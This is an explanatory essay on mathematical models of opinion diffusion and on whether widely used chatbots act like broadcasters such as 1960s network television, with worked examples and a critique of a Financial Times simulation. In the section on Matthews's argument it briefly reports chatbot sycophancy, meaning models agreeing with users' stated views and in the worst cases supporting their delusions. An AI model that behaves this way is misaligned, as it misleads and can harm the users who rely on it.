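# Whether a widely used chatbot acts as a broadcaster in models of opinion diffusion, and how network structure changes its influence

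## How opinion-diffusion models work and what makes a source a broadcaster

An opinion-diffusion model is a mathematical rule for how people's opinions change as they take in the opinions of others. Many such models also include a source that reaches everyone directly, which usually represents a newspaper or a television network. It is not obvious whether a chatbot with a very large audience should be modeled the same way.

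Suppose that in the week before a city votes on rent control, several million people ask the same chatbot whether rent control works, and each reads a few paragraphs in reply. A television bulletin on the subject might reach about as many people. Can a modeller treat the chatbot's answers the same way as the bulletin?

Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, States United's *AI and Elections* forecast that millions of Americans would probably ask AI platforms how to take part in the vote. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company had by October 20 connected ChatGPT to a single compiled source of registration rules, deadlines and voting locations. This resembles a broadcaster's use of one bulletin for its whole audience. But a broadcast gives everyone the same message, and when States United put common voter questions to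 ChatGPT and Google AI, the replies were incomplete and inconsistent. Those questions had correct answers, so replies to contested questions presumably have more room to differ.

### Repeated averaging

The simplest models represent an opinion as a number x between 0 and 1, where, for example, 0 means firmly against rent control and 1 means firmly for it. The network is a table of weights called the influence matrix W. Its entry wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, so every row sums to 1. People also give some weight to their own current view, so wᵢᵢ can be above zero. Attention need not be mutual, since a columnist's readers may give the columnist a large weight and get none back. The network structure is the pattern of who listens to whom, regardless of what anyone says.

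Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, survey more than a dozen rules for turning today's opinions into tomorrow's. The oldest of those that treat opinions as continuous numbers is the DeGroot rule, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, under which each person moves to the weighted average of what they hear:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

A three-person network from *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) illustrates opinion averaging. Ann, as we'll call the first person, gives equal weight to her own opinion and Ben's. Cal gives equal weight to his own and Ben's, and Ben gives a third each to Ann's, his own and Cal's. Ann and Cal don't hear each other directly. In this example, Ann's opinion starts at 0, Ben's at 0.9 and Cal's at 0.3.

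After one step, Ann is at (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.45, Ben at (0 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3 = 0.40 and Cal at (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60. The second step applies the same weights to these new numbers. Ann moves to (0.45 + 0.40)/2 = 0.425, Ben to (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.60)/3 = 0.483 and Cal to (0.40 + 0.60)/2 = 0.50. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 0.9 to 0.2 to 0.075, and keeps shrinking until all three are at about 0.471.

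That differs from the plain average of their starting opinions, which is 0.40. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that in this network the final opinion gives weight 2/7 to Ann's starting view, 3/7 to Ben's and 2/7 to Cal's. Ben counts for more because two other people listen to him. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) gives a shortcut for networks like this one, where links run both ways and people divide their attention equally. Each person's weight is the number of people they hear, including themselves, divided by the sum of those numbers across the group, which here gives 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The social psychologist John French, who proposed an early version of the averaging rule, wanted this measure of each member's power over the group's collective opinion, while DeGroot meant the rule as a way for experts to merge their probability estimates.

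Under the DeGroot rule, a group reaches complete agreement if everyone gives some weight to their own current view and at least one person's opinion can reach everyone else through a chain of listeners. When these conditions hold, the size of the weights affects which opinion the group settles on and how fast, but not whether it agrees. In other networks, agreement can fail. For example, two people who listen only to each other and give their own views no weight swap opinions forever, and two groups that never listen to each other settle on separate answers.

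### Stubbornness and lasting disagreement

Many opinion-diffusion models end in universal agreement, but real populations do not. The psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce the split communities that field studies reported.

One answer is that people do not let go of where they started. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a weight λ, stubbornness, which each person keeps on their starting opinion at every step:

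xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

With λ = 0 this is the DeGroot rule again, and with λ = 1 the person never changes opinion. (Proskurnikov and Tempo and Shirzadi and colleagues use λ for a person's susceptibility to others, which is one minus the λ used here.) The table shows the opinions of Ann, Ben and Cal under both rules, with stubbornness of 0.5 for all three under the second rule.

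| | DeGroot: Ann, Ben, Cal | Friedkin-Johnsen, λ = 0.5: Ann, Ben, Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.90, 0.30 | 0, 0.90, 0.30 |
| After one step | 0.45, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.225, 0.65, 0.45 |
| After two steps | 0.425, 0.483, 0.50 | 0.219, 0.671, 0.425 |
| Long run | 0.471, 0.471, 0.471 | 0.223, 0.669, 0.423 |

In the right-hand column, the three opinions move closer and then stop, with Ann and Ben still 0.45 apart. If all three held an opinion of 0.471, they would stay there under DeGroot, because the average of three identical numbers is that number. Under Friedkin-Johnsen, Ann's next opinion would be half her starting opinion of 0 plus half of 0.471, or about 0.24, so the three would no longer agree. This happens because Friedkin-Johnsen adds each person's starting opinion back in with the same weight every round, whereas DeGroot uses it only in the first. In general, a shared opinion c can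 last only if everyone with λ above zero started at c.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust these models. Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that experiments have validated the Friedkin-Johnsen rule on small and medium-sized groups, which is more support than most opinion models have. Mossel and Tamuz think that models of opinion exchange reveal very little about real life and serve at most as allegories. A discussion group differs greatly from a national audience, so it is safer to use the rules to work out which way an influence runs and what it depends on. They are a poor basis for forecasting its size.

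### Adding a source

A source enters as one more voice that people listen to. Let s be its position on the same 0-to-1 scale, and let β, attention to the source, be the share of a person's social listening that goes to it and not to other people:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) [ (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βᵢ s ]

Suppose that at the first step, with λ = 0.5, Ben gives a fifth of his social listening to a source at s = 1. The opinions of the people around him average 0.40, so the source raises the average he hears to 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. After allowing for his stubbornness, his opinion is 0.71 instead of 0.65, a difference of 0.06 in one step. The cumulative effect, once Ann and Cal have also heard from Ben, depends on all the weights together.

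Proskurnikov and Tempo trace this old idea to a model by Michael Taylor, in which people influence one another while communication sources such as mass media have fixed opinions. Each person has a separate "persuasibility constant" for each source, and these constants can be zero for some people.

However, even an excellent fit to an equation with a constant s does not show that a population has a broadcaster. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions among language models and fitted equations of this kind to the results. Adding a constant pull towards a fixed opinion cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. This term has the same form as βs above, but the simulations had no broadcaster, and the pull represented the language models' own leaning on the topic. Showing that a source is a broadcaster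 requires looking at what it does.

### Three other families of model

Averaging is not the only way to represent influence, and three alternatives recur in work on media.

In a voter model people hold one of two opinions, and at each step everyone copies a randomly chosen neighbour, with the odds set by the attention weights. (The chance that a person holds the opinion labelled 1 at a given moment equals that person's DeGroot opinion, as Mossel and Tamuz show, so the two families are closer than they look.)

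In a bounded-confidence model people average only with those whose opinions already lie within a set distance of their own.

In political scientist Robert Axelrod's model, each person has a list of cultural traits. A person interacts with a neighbour with a probability equal to the share of traits they have in common, and then copies one of the neighbour's traits that differs from their own.

### Five conditions for a broadcaster

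Modellers can add a media source to all these families of models, and they have done so in several ways that are easy to confuse. Five conditions distinguish a broadcaster from similar sources: reach, sameness, independence, constancy and common knowledge. The standard models with a fixed source assume the first four. Common knowledge comes from philosophy and political science, and none of the rules above has a term for it.

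Reach means that the source gets to most people directly, without friends passing the message on; in the notation, β is above zero for most of the population. *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2007) puts Axelrod's people on a grid where each has four neighbours, and makes the media everyone's fifth neighbour. Each person turns to the media with the same probability, which the paper interprets as the chance that the message catches that person's attention. The message can reach people without influencing them, because an Axelrod person who shares no trait with it cannot interact with it. Similarly, in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence* (2026), people meet a media source with a set probability but shift towards it only if its opinion is already near theirs.

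Sameness means that the source gives everyone the same message, so s has no subscript for the listener. González-Avella and colleagues contrast "broadcast", such as worldwide television channels, with "narrowcast", such as local or regional television. If each person had a private sᵢ, the source would be mathematically indistinguishable from a personal prejudice. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that Taylor's media model can be written in an equivalent form in which everyone has such a prejudice.

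Independence means that the audience does not set the message. The "broadcast" of González-Avella and colleagues fails this condition, because their global message is always the most common trait in the population on each feature. In *Setting the Agenda*, Pinto, Balenzuela and Dorso (2015) drew the same distinction in earlier work, between fixed media that get no feedback and media that adopt whatever is most popular. They found both unsatisfactory. A fixed medium is an oversimplification because real newspapers monitor their readers, but a medium that only mirrors its readers has no purpose of its own. They compromised by fixing one feature of the medium, the topic it promotes, and letting the other nine follow the audience. When those nine followed the people who had not yet taken up the topic, the whole population came to agree with the medium at every setting they tried, so a source can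 gain influence by giving up some independence.

Constancy means that the source holds its position over time, so s has no time index either. A source can be independent without being constant. For example, a new owner can suddenly change a newspaper's position without any reader asking for it. No outlet is strictly constant, but the approximation works well enough when the source changes slowly compared with its audience's opinions.

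A message is common knowledge when everyone has heard it, knows that others have, and knows that the others know this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this in advance but think that nobody else does. Once one student mentions it aloud, everyone knows that everyone knows. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* describes a televised presidential inauguration as working the same way, because viewers know that the rest of the country is watching too.

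Under the averaging rules, the opinions of five million people change in the same way whether each person hears s alone or they all hear it together. For some decisions, though, the difference is large. The political scientist Michael Chwe explained why in a guest article that Farrell (2015) published as *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge. What's common knowledge?* If millions of people would each join a march only if a million others came, telling every one of them privately may leave them all at home, since none can count on the rest having heard. People do seem to reason this way. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) found that people infer shared awareness far more from events witnessed in public than from private ones. In the rent-control case, a voter wondering whether the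 policy lowers rents needs only the answer, but a tenant deciding whether to join a rent strike also needs to know who else has heard the call.

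## What the models predict when one source reaches everyone

A source that keeps repeating one position can gain far more influence than its first broadcast suggests, because people go on hearing it and also pick up its position from one another. In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the size of the gain depends on the attention people pay to the source, β, and on their stubbornness, λ. If both are the same for everyone, the rule with a constant source at s is

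xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) [ (1 − β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + β s ]

For example, with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a person's new opinion is 30% their starting opinion, 63% the current opinions of the people they listen to, and 7% the source's position.

### The long-run weight of a constant source

The algebra is easiest for the average opinion, m, in a network with mutual and equal ties, where each person gives every other person exactly as much attention as they get back. Listening in such a network pulls opinions together without moving their average. (Ann, Ben and Cal's average could drift from 0.40 to 0.471 because their ties were unequal.) Averaging the rule over the whole population therefore gives

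m(t+1) = λ m(0) + (1 − λ)(1 − β) m(t) + (1 − λ)β s

In the long run the average stops changing, so m(t+1) and m(t) are the same number, m\*. Moving the terms in m\* to one side gives

m\* [ 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − β) ] = λ m(0) + (1 − λ)β s

The bracket multiplies out to λ + (1 − λ)β. Dividing by it gives

m\* = [ λ m(0) + (1 − λ)β s ] / [ λ + (1 − λ)β ]

The number that multiplies s is the long-run source weight, the share of the final opinion that traces back to the source:

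source weight = (1 − λ)β / ( λ + (1 − λ)β )

The rest of the weight, λ / (λ + (1 − λ)β), falls on starting opinions. Other people's current opinions have no separate term because they too derive entirely from starting opinions and the source. This is also why the influence matrix W drops out when everyone has the same λ and β.

Amplification compares the long run with the first step. Before the first step the average is m(0), so that step moves it by (1 − λ)β (s − m(0)). The long-run shift is the source weight times the same distance, s − m(0). Dividing the second by the first leaves

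amplification = 1 / ( λ + (1 − λ)β )

Suppose a population's average opinion on rent control starts at 0.40, and a source at 0.70 gets a tenth of everyone's social listening. With λ = 0.3, the first step raises the average by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.021. The source weight is 0.07/0.37, or 19%, so the long-run shift is 0.19 × 0.30, about 0.057. Each rise is 63% of the one before, so the average climbs from 0.400 to 0.421, 0.434, 0.443 and so on, levelling off at 0.457. The table repeats the calculation for less stubborn populations.

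| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the first step | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Long-run shift | 0.057 | 0.142 | 0.300 |
| Long-run source weight | 19% | 47% | 100% |
| Amplification | 2.7 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Steps to cover half the long-run shift | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The first row hardly changes from left to right, while the second grows fivefold. Someone who measured only the source's immediate effect would find the three populations nearly alike.

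The right-hand column is an extreme case. Mossel and Tamuz set students the exercise of working out where a DeGroot group ends up if one member is a "cheater" who never changes position. The group ends up at the cheater's position, because everyone else keeps adjusting. The same holds for a source at λ = 0, whatever its share of attention. The population covers half the distance to s in one step with β = 0.5 and in 69 steps with β = 0.01, but it converges to s in both cases. An outlet with 1% of a country's attention seems unlikely to eventually convert everyone, so a forecast that leaves out stubbornness is of little use.

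Amplification also depends on the source continuing. If it stops after one step, a population with λ = 0.3 keeps only 70% of the remaining shift at each later step, because people's starting opinions keep pulling them back. The shift of 0.021 falls to 0.015, then to 0.010, and eventually to zero. At λ = 0, the average opinion would keep the whole shift permanently. The long-run figures therefore describe a source that keeps repeating the same message, like a nightly bulletin, and greatly overstate the effect of a single broadcast.

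Under this rule, more attention always means more influence. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example raises the source weight from 19% to 32%. But the rule assumes people give the source the same attention however far its position is from their own. Some models drop that assumption, and in those a louder source can have fewer followers.

### When people ignore distant opinions

Hegselmann and Krause (2015), in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders*, added a constant signal to the bounded-confidence model and found that a more intense signal may have less effect. In this model, people are influenced by the signal, as by any other opinion, only if it lies within a distance ε of their own.

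An example with two people shows how this works. The source's opinion is 0.9, and each person hears only opinions within ε = 0.2 of their own. Dan starts at 0.72, close enough to hear the source. Eve starts at 0.55, too far from the source but close enough to hear Dan. Each moves to the plain average of every opinion they hear, including their own.

If the source counts as much as one person, Dan moves to (0.55 + 0.72 + 0.9)/3 = 0.723 and Eve to (0.55 + 0.72)/2 = 0.635. Dan then moves slowly towards the source and Eve follows, reaching 0.716 by the third step. That is within 0.2 of the source, so she now hears it directly, and both end up at 0.9.

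If the source counts as much as ten people, Dan jumps to 0.856 in a single step, while Eve again reaches 0.635. The gap between them is now 0.221, which is too wide for them to influence each other, so Dan goes on to 0.9 and Eve stays at 0.635. In this example, the source converts both people if it counts as one to six people, but only Dan if it counts as seven or more. The source can influence Eve only after Dan has drawn her closer to it, and a heavily weighted source pulls Dan out of her range before that happens.

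Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, looked for the same effect in a larger group. He simulated 50 ordinary people with opinions spread evenly over the scale and a bloc of "radicals" whose opinions stayed fixed at 0.9. He varied the number of radicals from 1 to 50 and ε from 0.01 to 0.5. A bloc of m radicals is equivalent to one charismatic leader or media source that counts m times.

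For one range of ε, adding radicals steadily but mildly lowered the number of ordinary people who ended up at 0.9. For another range, a few radicals converted nobody, a somewhat larger bloc suddenly converted all 50 ordinary people, and a still larger bloc converted fewer. Hegselmann shows these ranges on a colour map but doesn't give numerical values for their boundaries.

He also ran a version in which people average their open-mindedness along with their opinions. The radicals have ε = 0, so contact with them makes people less willing to listen to anyone whose opinion is far from their own. In this version, everyone converted only if people started out much more open-minded.

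The exact ranges deserve little trust, mostly for reasons Hegselmann gives himself. He ran each combination only once, from the same evenly spaced starting opinions, and warned that this could hide the effects of clumps and gaps in a random population. He later wrote in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) that the original analysis of the model had wrongly suggested smooth changes as ε increases, and that the transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". The mechanism is more reliable, because anyone can check it by hand with Dan and Eve. It requires people who stop listening at some distance, and a source strong enough to pull its nearest listeners beyond that distance from the others before the others catch up.

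### A strong message in Axelrod's model

In Axelrod's model, people who share no cultural trait ignore one another, so a strong message can cut people off from their neighbours. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci simulated 2,500 people on a 50-by-50 grid, each with ten features, such as language or religion, and 35 possible traits for every feature. At each step, a randomly chosen person interacted with a fixed media message with probability B, and otherwise with a neighbour, following Axelrod's usual rule for copying traits in both cases.

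Without the message, the grid always settled on a single culture, which could be any possible one. With B = 0.005, it settled on the message's culture, as one would expect of a broadcaster. But when B exceeded about 0.05, the grid broke up into several cultures, and their number grew as B increased.

The paper explains this result by how quickly people copy the message. At the start, (34/35)¹⁰ of the people, or about 75%, have no trait in common with the message and cannot respond to it. If the message is weak, the other 25% adopt its traits slowly and pass some of them on while they still resemble their neighbours, who then have something in common with the message too. If the message is strong, the 25% soon copy it completely. Many of them then have nothing in common with their neighbours, and the spread stops.

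The threshold falls as the number of possible traits per feature rises, because the population starts out more varied. It reaches zero at about 54 traits, and beyond that number the grid fragments with or without a message.

The 2007 study by González-Avella and colleagues tested both sides of this boundary with five features. With 10 traits per feature, people became uniform without a message, and a strong message made them diverse. With 30 traits, they stayed divided without a message, and a very weak one (B = 0.0005) reduced the number of cultures. The weak message acted as a small disturbance that got people interacting again after they had stopped. The study is weaker evidence about broadcasters than the 2005 result because its media follow their audience.

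Much larger simulations later undermined the threshold. *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (Peres and Fontanari, 2009) used a fixed message, five features and five traits, and grids of up to nine million people. When each person turned to the message 1% of the time, grids of up to 360,000 people seemed to be heading for a single culture, but above a million people the trend reversed and several cultures survived. Peres and Fontanari estimated from these runs that an infinitely large grid has about 260 × p⁴·³⁸ cultural regions per person, where p is the probability of turning to the message. That is one region for about every 1,900 people at p = 0.05, but only one for every two million or so at p = 0.01. A simulation of 2,500 people was too small to detect regions that rare, so the apparent threshold came from the size of the grid.

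This suggests that in a large enough population any fixed message, however weak, prevents uniformity, but two details of the method call for caution. Peres and Fontanari ended each run when no two neighbours could still influence each other, even if the message could still change somebody, and they inferred that earlier studies did the same. The final counts may therefore include people whom the message could still have changed. They also tested only one combination of features and traits, although they saw no reason why others should behave differently. They wrote that they had "no idea" why media increase diversity in the model, so they evidently did not consider the explanation based on speed settled.

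The model's predictions also depend on its rule for contact with the media. *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* changes that rule, adds random changes of trait, and compares the model's predictions with data on a media campaign that promoted vasectomy in Brazil. Such comparisons are needed to find out which rule resembles real audiences. Until then, the Axelrod results show that a uniform message need not produce a uniform public, but not how often it fails to.

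### Two sources that disagree

A source may also fail to bring a population round because another source is pulling the other way. Bhat and Redner (2019), in *Opinion Formation under Antagonistic Influences*, studied a voter model with two news outlets that permanently hold opposite opinions. Every voter can copy every other voter, and some or all of them can also copy an outlet. The outlets' strength relative to the voters is

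α = pℓ / (1 − p)

where ℓ is the fraction of voters with a link to a given outlet, and p sets how likely a voter is to copy an outlet compared with copying one particular fellow voter. With p = 1/2 the two are equally likely.

If α is below 1, chance dominates. The population drifts close to unanimity on one side or the other, and the average time to unanimity grows in proportion to the number of voters, N. If α is above 1, the outlets dominate, the population hovers around an even split, and the time to unanimity grows as N to the power α. For 1,000 voters and α = 2, this is on the order of a million rounds, compared with about a thousand when α is below 1. The same population would reach an even split within hundreds of rounds. When the outlets differ in strength, the exponent depends on the weaker one, so even a minor rival can delay unanimity for a very long time.

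The threshold α = 1 is extremely low. When everyone can copy everyone, each voter gets about 1/N of another voter's attention. At α = 1, each outlet that reaches all voters gets about the same share, which in a population of a million is a millionth of everyone's attention. If each outlet had a tenth of everyone's attention, α would be above 100,000, and the vote would stay within a few tenths of a percentage point of an even split almost all the time. Any outlet large enough to count as mass media is therefore far above the threshold. This threshold assumes that everyone can copy everyone. When Bhat and Redner divided the voters into two sparsely connected groups, each with its own outlet, unanimity took even longer and the two groups tended to hold opposite opinions.

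A louder outlet gains voters in this model, but it cannot win over all of them. If one outlet has three times the strength of the other, and both are well above the threshold, about three quarters of voters side with it on average. The averaging rule gives the same answer. With λ = 0 and two sources, the long-run average is (β₁s₁ + β₂s₂)/(β₁ + β₂), which is the sources' positions weighted by the attention each one gets.

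The problem remains when the model includes stubbornness. In the rent-control example, the source at 0.70 raised the average opinion from 0.40 to 0.457. Adding a second source at 0.10 with the same attention would hold the average at exactly 0.40. Each source would account for 16% of the final opinion, but a researcher who compared the averages before and after would see no change and might conclude that neither source had any influence.

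### What has to be measured

The source weight formula applies only to a source that meets the conditions of sameness, constancy and independence. *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources* (2019) states independence as an assumption about news outlets. If the source in the example were not independent and repeated the population's current average, the average would stay at 0.40, however large β was. Because the formula has a single s, it also doesn't cover a source that changes position. Bautista (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents*, considers such a case, in which an agent wants to change position drastically and keep the influence already gained over others.

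If a source does meet these conditions, its long-run influence depends on β and λ, and an ordinary persuasion experiment cannot separate the two. Such an experiment exposes people to the source once and records how far they move. Dividing that shift by the distance between the source's position and theirs gives (1 − λ)β, which is 0.07 in the example. But very different populations share that value:

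- With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.175, the source ends up with 10% of the weight.
- With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, it ends up with 19%.
- With λ = 0.05 and β = 0.074, it ends up with 58%.

All three would produce the same experimental result. To tell them apart, researchers need a separate estimate of λ, which they can get by following people after the exposure ends. If a whole population has been exposed and the source then stops, the average shift shrinks by a fraction λ at each step. An experiment that exposes only a few people is harder to interpret because their unexposed friends also pull them back, so the effect fades faster than it would from stubbornness alone.

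The equation does not fix the length of a step, which could be a day or a month, and the values of β and λ depend on that length. Researchers who measure β over a single conversation and λ over a year have to convert both to the same interval before using them in the equation.

Time spent is also a poor measure of β, because a person may talk with friends for an hour, read one paragraph from a source they trust, and give the paragraph more weight. Surveys of media use can show for whom β is zero, but estimating its size for everyone else requires evidence that their opinions changed. If people disregard a source that is far from their own view, as in the bounded-confidence and Axelrod models, one average β for the whole population will be misleading. Researchers would then need to estimate β separately for people who start near the source's position and people who start far from it.

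## The view that a chatbot is a broadcaster like network television

In 2026 several writers argued that chatbots are starting to give a divided public roughly the same account of the world, as American network television did in the 1960s. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes two kinds of communication technology. A diverging technology gives people more varied accounts of the world, and their beliefs spread apart. Matthews's examples are social media and the printing press, which let Protestants spread their ideas far more widely than earlier heretics had. A converging technology narrows the range of accounts and draws beliefs together. Matthews thinks the best example is television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, and that language models, the systems behind chatbots, look like another.

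### Three networks and a handful of chatbots

For much of that period Americans had three national newscasts, on NBC, ABC and CBS. Matthews cites audience figures from Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were showing one of the three, and by the mid-1970s 75% were. These figures leave out everyone who wasn't watching television. They are good evidence of reach, but they don't measure β, the weight viewers gave the news compared with their friends.

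Three networks act as one broadcaster only if their messages are much the same. In the averaging rule, three sources at the same position s have the same effect as one source with their combined attention. Matthews thinks the networks' messages were much the same, because a channel with only two rivals gains far fewer viewers by being different than a channel with dozens. Ponce de Leon adds that all three relied heavily on official sources, which made it seem that everybody important held views within a narrow range.

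Chatbots have a different reason to agree. Companies train them in much the same way on very similar text. Matthews's main example comes from the social network X, after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over and whether lethal force was justified. Grok answered no to both questions, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

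One case can't establish how often chatbots agree, and this one is unusual because Grok replies publicly on X, where readers know that others can see the same answer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about rent control reads the answer alone. So even if every private answer were identical, those answers wouldn't create the common knowledge that network television did.

Matthews's argument concerns ordinary use. He cites an internal OpenAI study which found that people use ChatGPT to ask something about half the time, rather than to produce writing or complete a task. A person who asks a question with no special instructions and little context gets basically the same behaviour from the model as anyone else. Matthews calls the theory provisional, and his main doubt is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with views its user has expressed. In the worst cases, chatbots have supported users'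 delusions. He suspects that this happens to a minority of users after very long exchanges, and that the threat of large payouts is pushing companies to reduce it, but he admits that it may be more common than he thinks.

The networks did not fully meet the conditions for a broadcaster. In 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Matthews writes that within a few years the same remarks would have been perfectly acceptable, because the mood of the country and of the news organisations had changed. The networks' position therefore moved over time, partly with their audience. If they still count as broadcasters, a chatbot whose answers drift slowly from one version to the next can count as one too.

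This episode also shows a drawback of convergence that the historian Stephen Mihm (2026) stresses in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*. Mihm credits the old networks with holding polarisation down, and blames its later growth partly on the spread of cable channels, from 82 national networks in 1992 to 174 in 1998, and then on the internet. But the old networks held polarisation down by marginalising dissenting voices, and Mihm expects chatbots to favour conventional wisdom in the same way.

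### Where the shared position would lie

If chatbots do act as one source, their effect depends on that source's position, s. Mihm expects s to lie in the middle. A language model produces the likeliest answer given its training text, so Mihm reasons that it will distil whatever consensus the text contains and be "something like a digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS news presenter known for his neutrality.

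In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media took influence away from experts and established gatekeepers, and that language models are giving it back to the experts. The essay builds on Matthews's argument, as the Ukrainian news site Hvylya explains. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's essay at length, including its commercial reasoning. Williams argues that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false answers would spoil the product and expose the companies to lawsuits and reputational damage. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that the companies' most important customers are businesses, and that lawyers and bankers have no use for a model that gets its facts wrong.

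Williams also expects chatbots to convey the expert view better than experts do, because they can answer each person's particular doubts without getting tired and are polite where human experts often sound condescending. A television bulletin can't do that, but this difference alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. Such tailoring would raise β and leave s unchanged, since two people who hear different arguments for the same conclusion still receive the same s.

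The two accounts lead to different predictions when experts and the public disagree. Suppose most of the public favours rent control and most economists reject it. A chatbot in the middle of public opinion would draw people closer together and leave the average opinion unchanged. A chatbot that sided with the economists would also draw people closer together, but it would move the average towards the economists' view.

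Williams expects an effect only "at the margin" and thinks policy matters more, Hvylya reports. He also concedes, according to Hvylya, that experts are often wrong and that a public relying on a few similar systems may end up with less diverse ideas. Roper worries mainly about ownership. A handful of technology companies control the chatbots, and he thinks they have less interest in holding the powerful to account than an average media house does. Such an owner could also change s, so it may not stay constant.

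The economist Lionel Page (2026) argues in *Power to the laypeople!* that AI will reduce the market power of experts. Both this and Williams's seemingly opposite claim could be right, since people might hear more expert opinion while depending less on any particular expert for it.

### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to test the idea with numbers in a column of 28 March 2026. He began with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies as coming from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist who criticised the column in UnHerd (2026), describes the next steps. Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users and gave half of them beliefs drawn from the survey. The simulated users then discussed politics with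 each chatbot. He calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the user's first stated opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reprints a passage reporting that all the chatbots nudged people away from the extremes. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, which moved most people slightly rightwards but moved conservative hardliners back towards the centre. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulled conversations towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly leftwards but moved the far left back towards the centre.

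The 80/20 calculation is a single step of the averaging rule, with no social network. If λ = 0 and nobody listens to anyone else, so that wᵢᵢ = 1 for every person, setting β = 0.2 gives

xᵢ(1) = 0.8 xᵢ(0) + 0.2 s

The table applies this to three invented users, on a scale where 0 is the far left and 1 is the far right. In the last row, the chatbot's reply is halfway between 0.45 and the user's opinion.

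| | Left hardliner | Moderate | Right hardliner | Gap between hardliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chatbot replies at 0.45 to everyone | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot replies at 1 to everyone | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot meets each user halfway | 0.09 | 0.495 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The gap between the hardliners shrinks by a fifth in both the second and third rows, although the chatbot in the third row is as far right as the scale allows. Any reply that is the same for everyone has this effect, because the formula moves each person a fifth of the way to the same point. So the formula builds in some of the convergence. But it doesn't guarantee that a hardliner on either side moves towards the centre. That happens only if the reply is less extreme than the hardliner's own view, so it depends on where the chatbots' replies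 lay, which Burn-Murdoch could discover.

Like any one-off measurement, this single step doesn't determine the chatbot's long-run weight. The same 80/20 split fits both λ = 0 with β = 0.2, which gives the chatbot a long-run weight of 100%, and λ = 0.8 with β = 1, which gives it only 20%.

### Rosen-Birch's criticisms

Rosen-Birch objects that a language model arguing with another language model is a poor guide to how people change their minds. By his own account of the method, though, the 80/20 formula determined how the simulated users' opinions changed, and the users' role was to elicit replies from the chatbots. The objection still has some force, since real people may ask about politics in other ways and get different replies, or may not ask at all.

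His criticism of the 20% weight is more damaging. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science* by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities that measured how far language models could move people when instructed to persuade them. An ordinary chatbot answering a question has no such instruction, and Rosen-Birch points out that the study doesn't support a uniform 20% shift in any case. A smaller weight would shrink the effect without changing its direction. At 2%, a chatbot replying at 0.45 would narrow the gap between the hardliners only from 0.90 to 0.88.

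Giving everyone the same weight is also a problem, because the finding is about hardliners. If people ignore opinions far from their own, as in the bounded-confidence model, those at 0.05 and 0.95 are the least likely to listen to a chatbot at 0.45. People may also seldom ask about politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that persuasive ability will easily become real-world influence.

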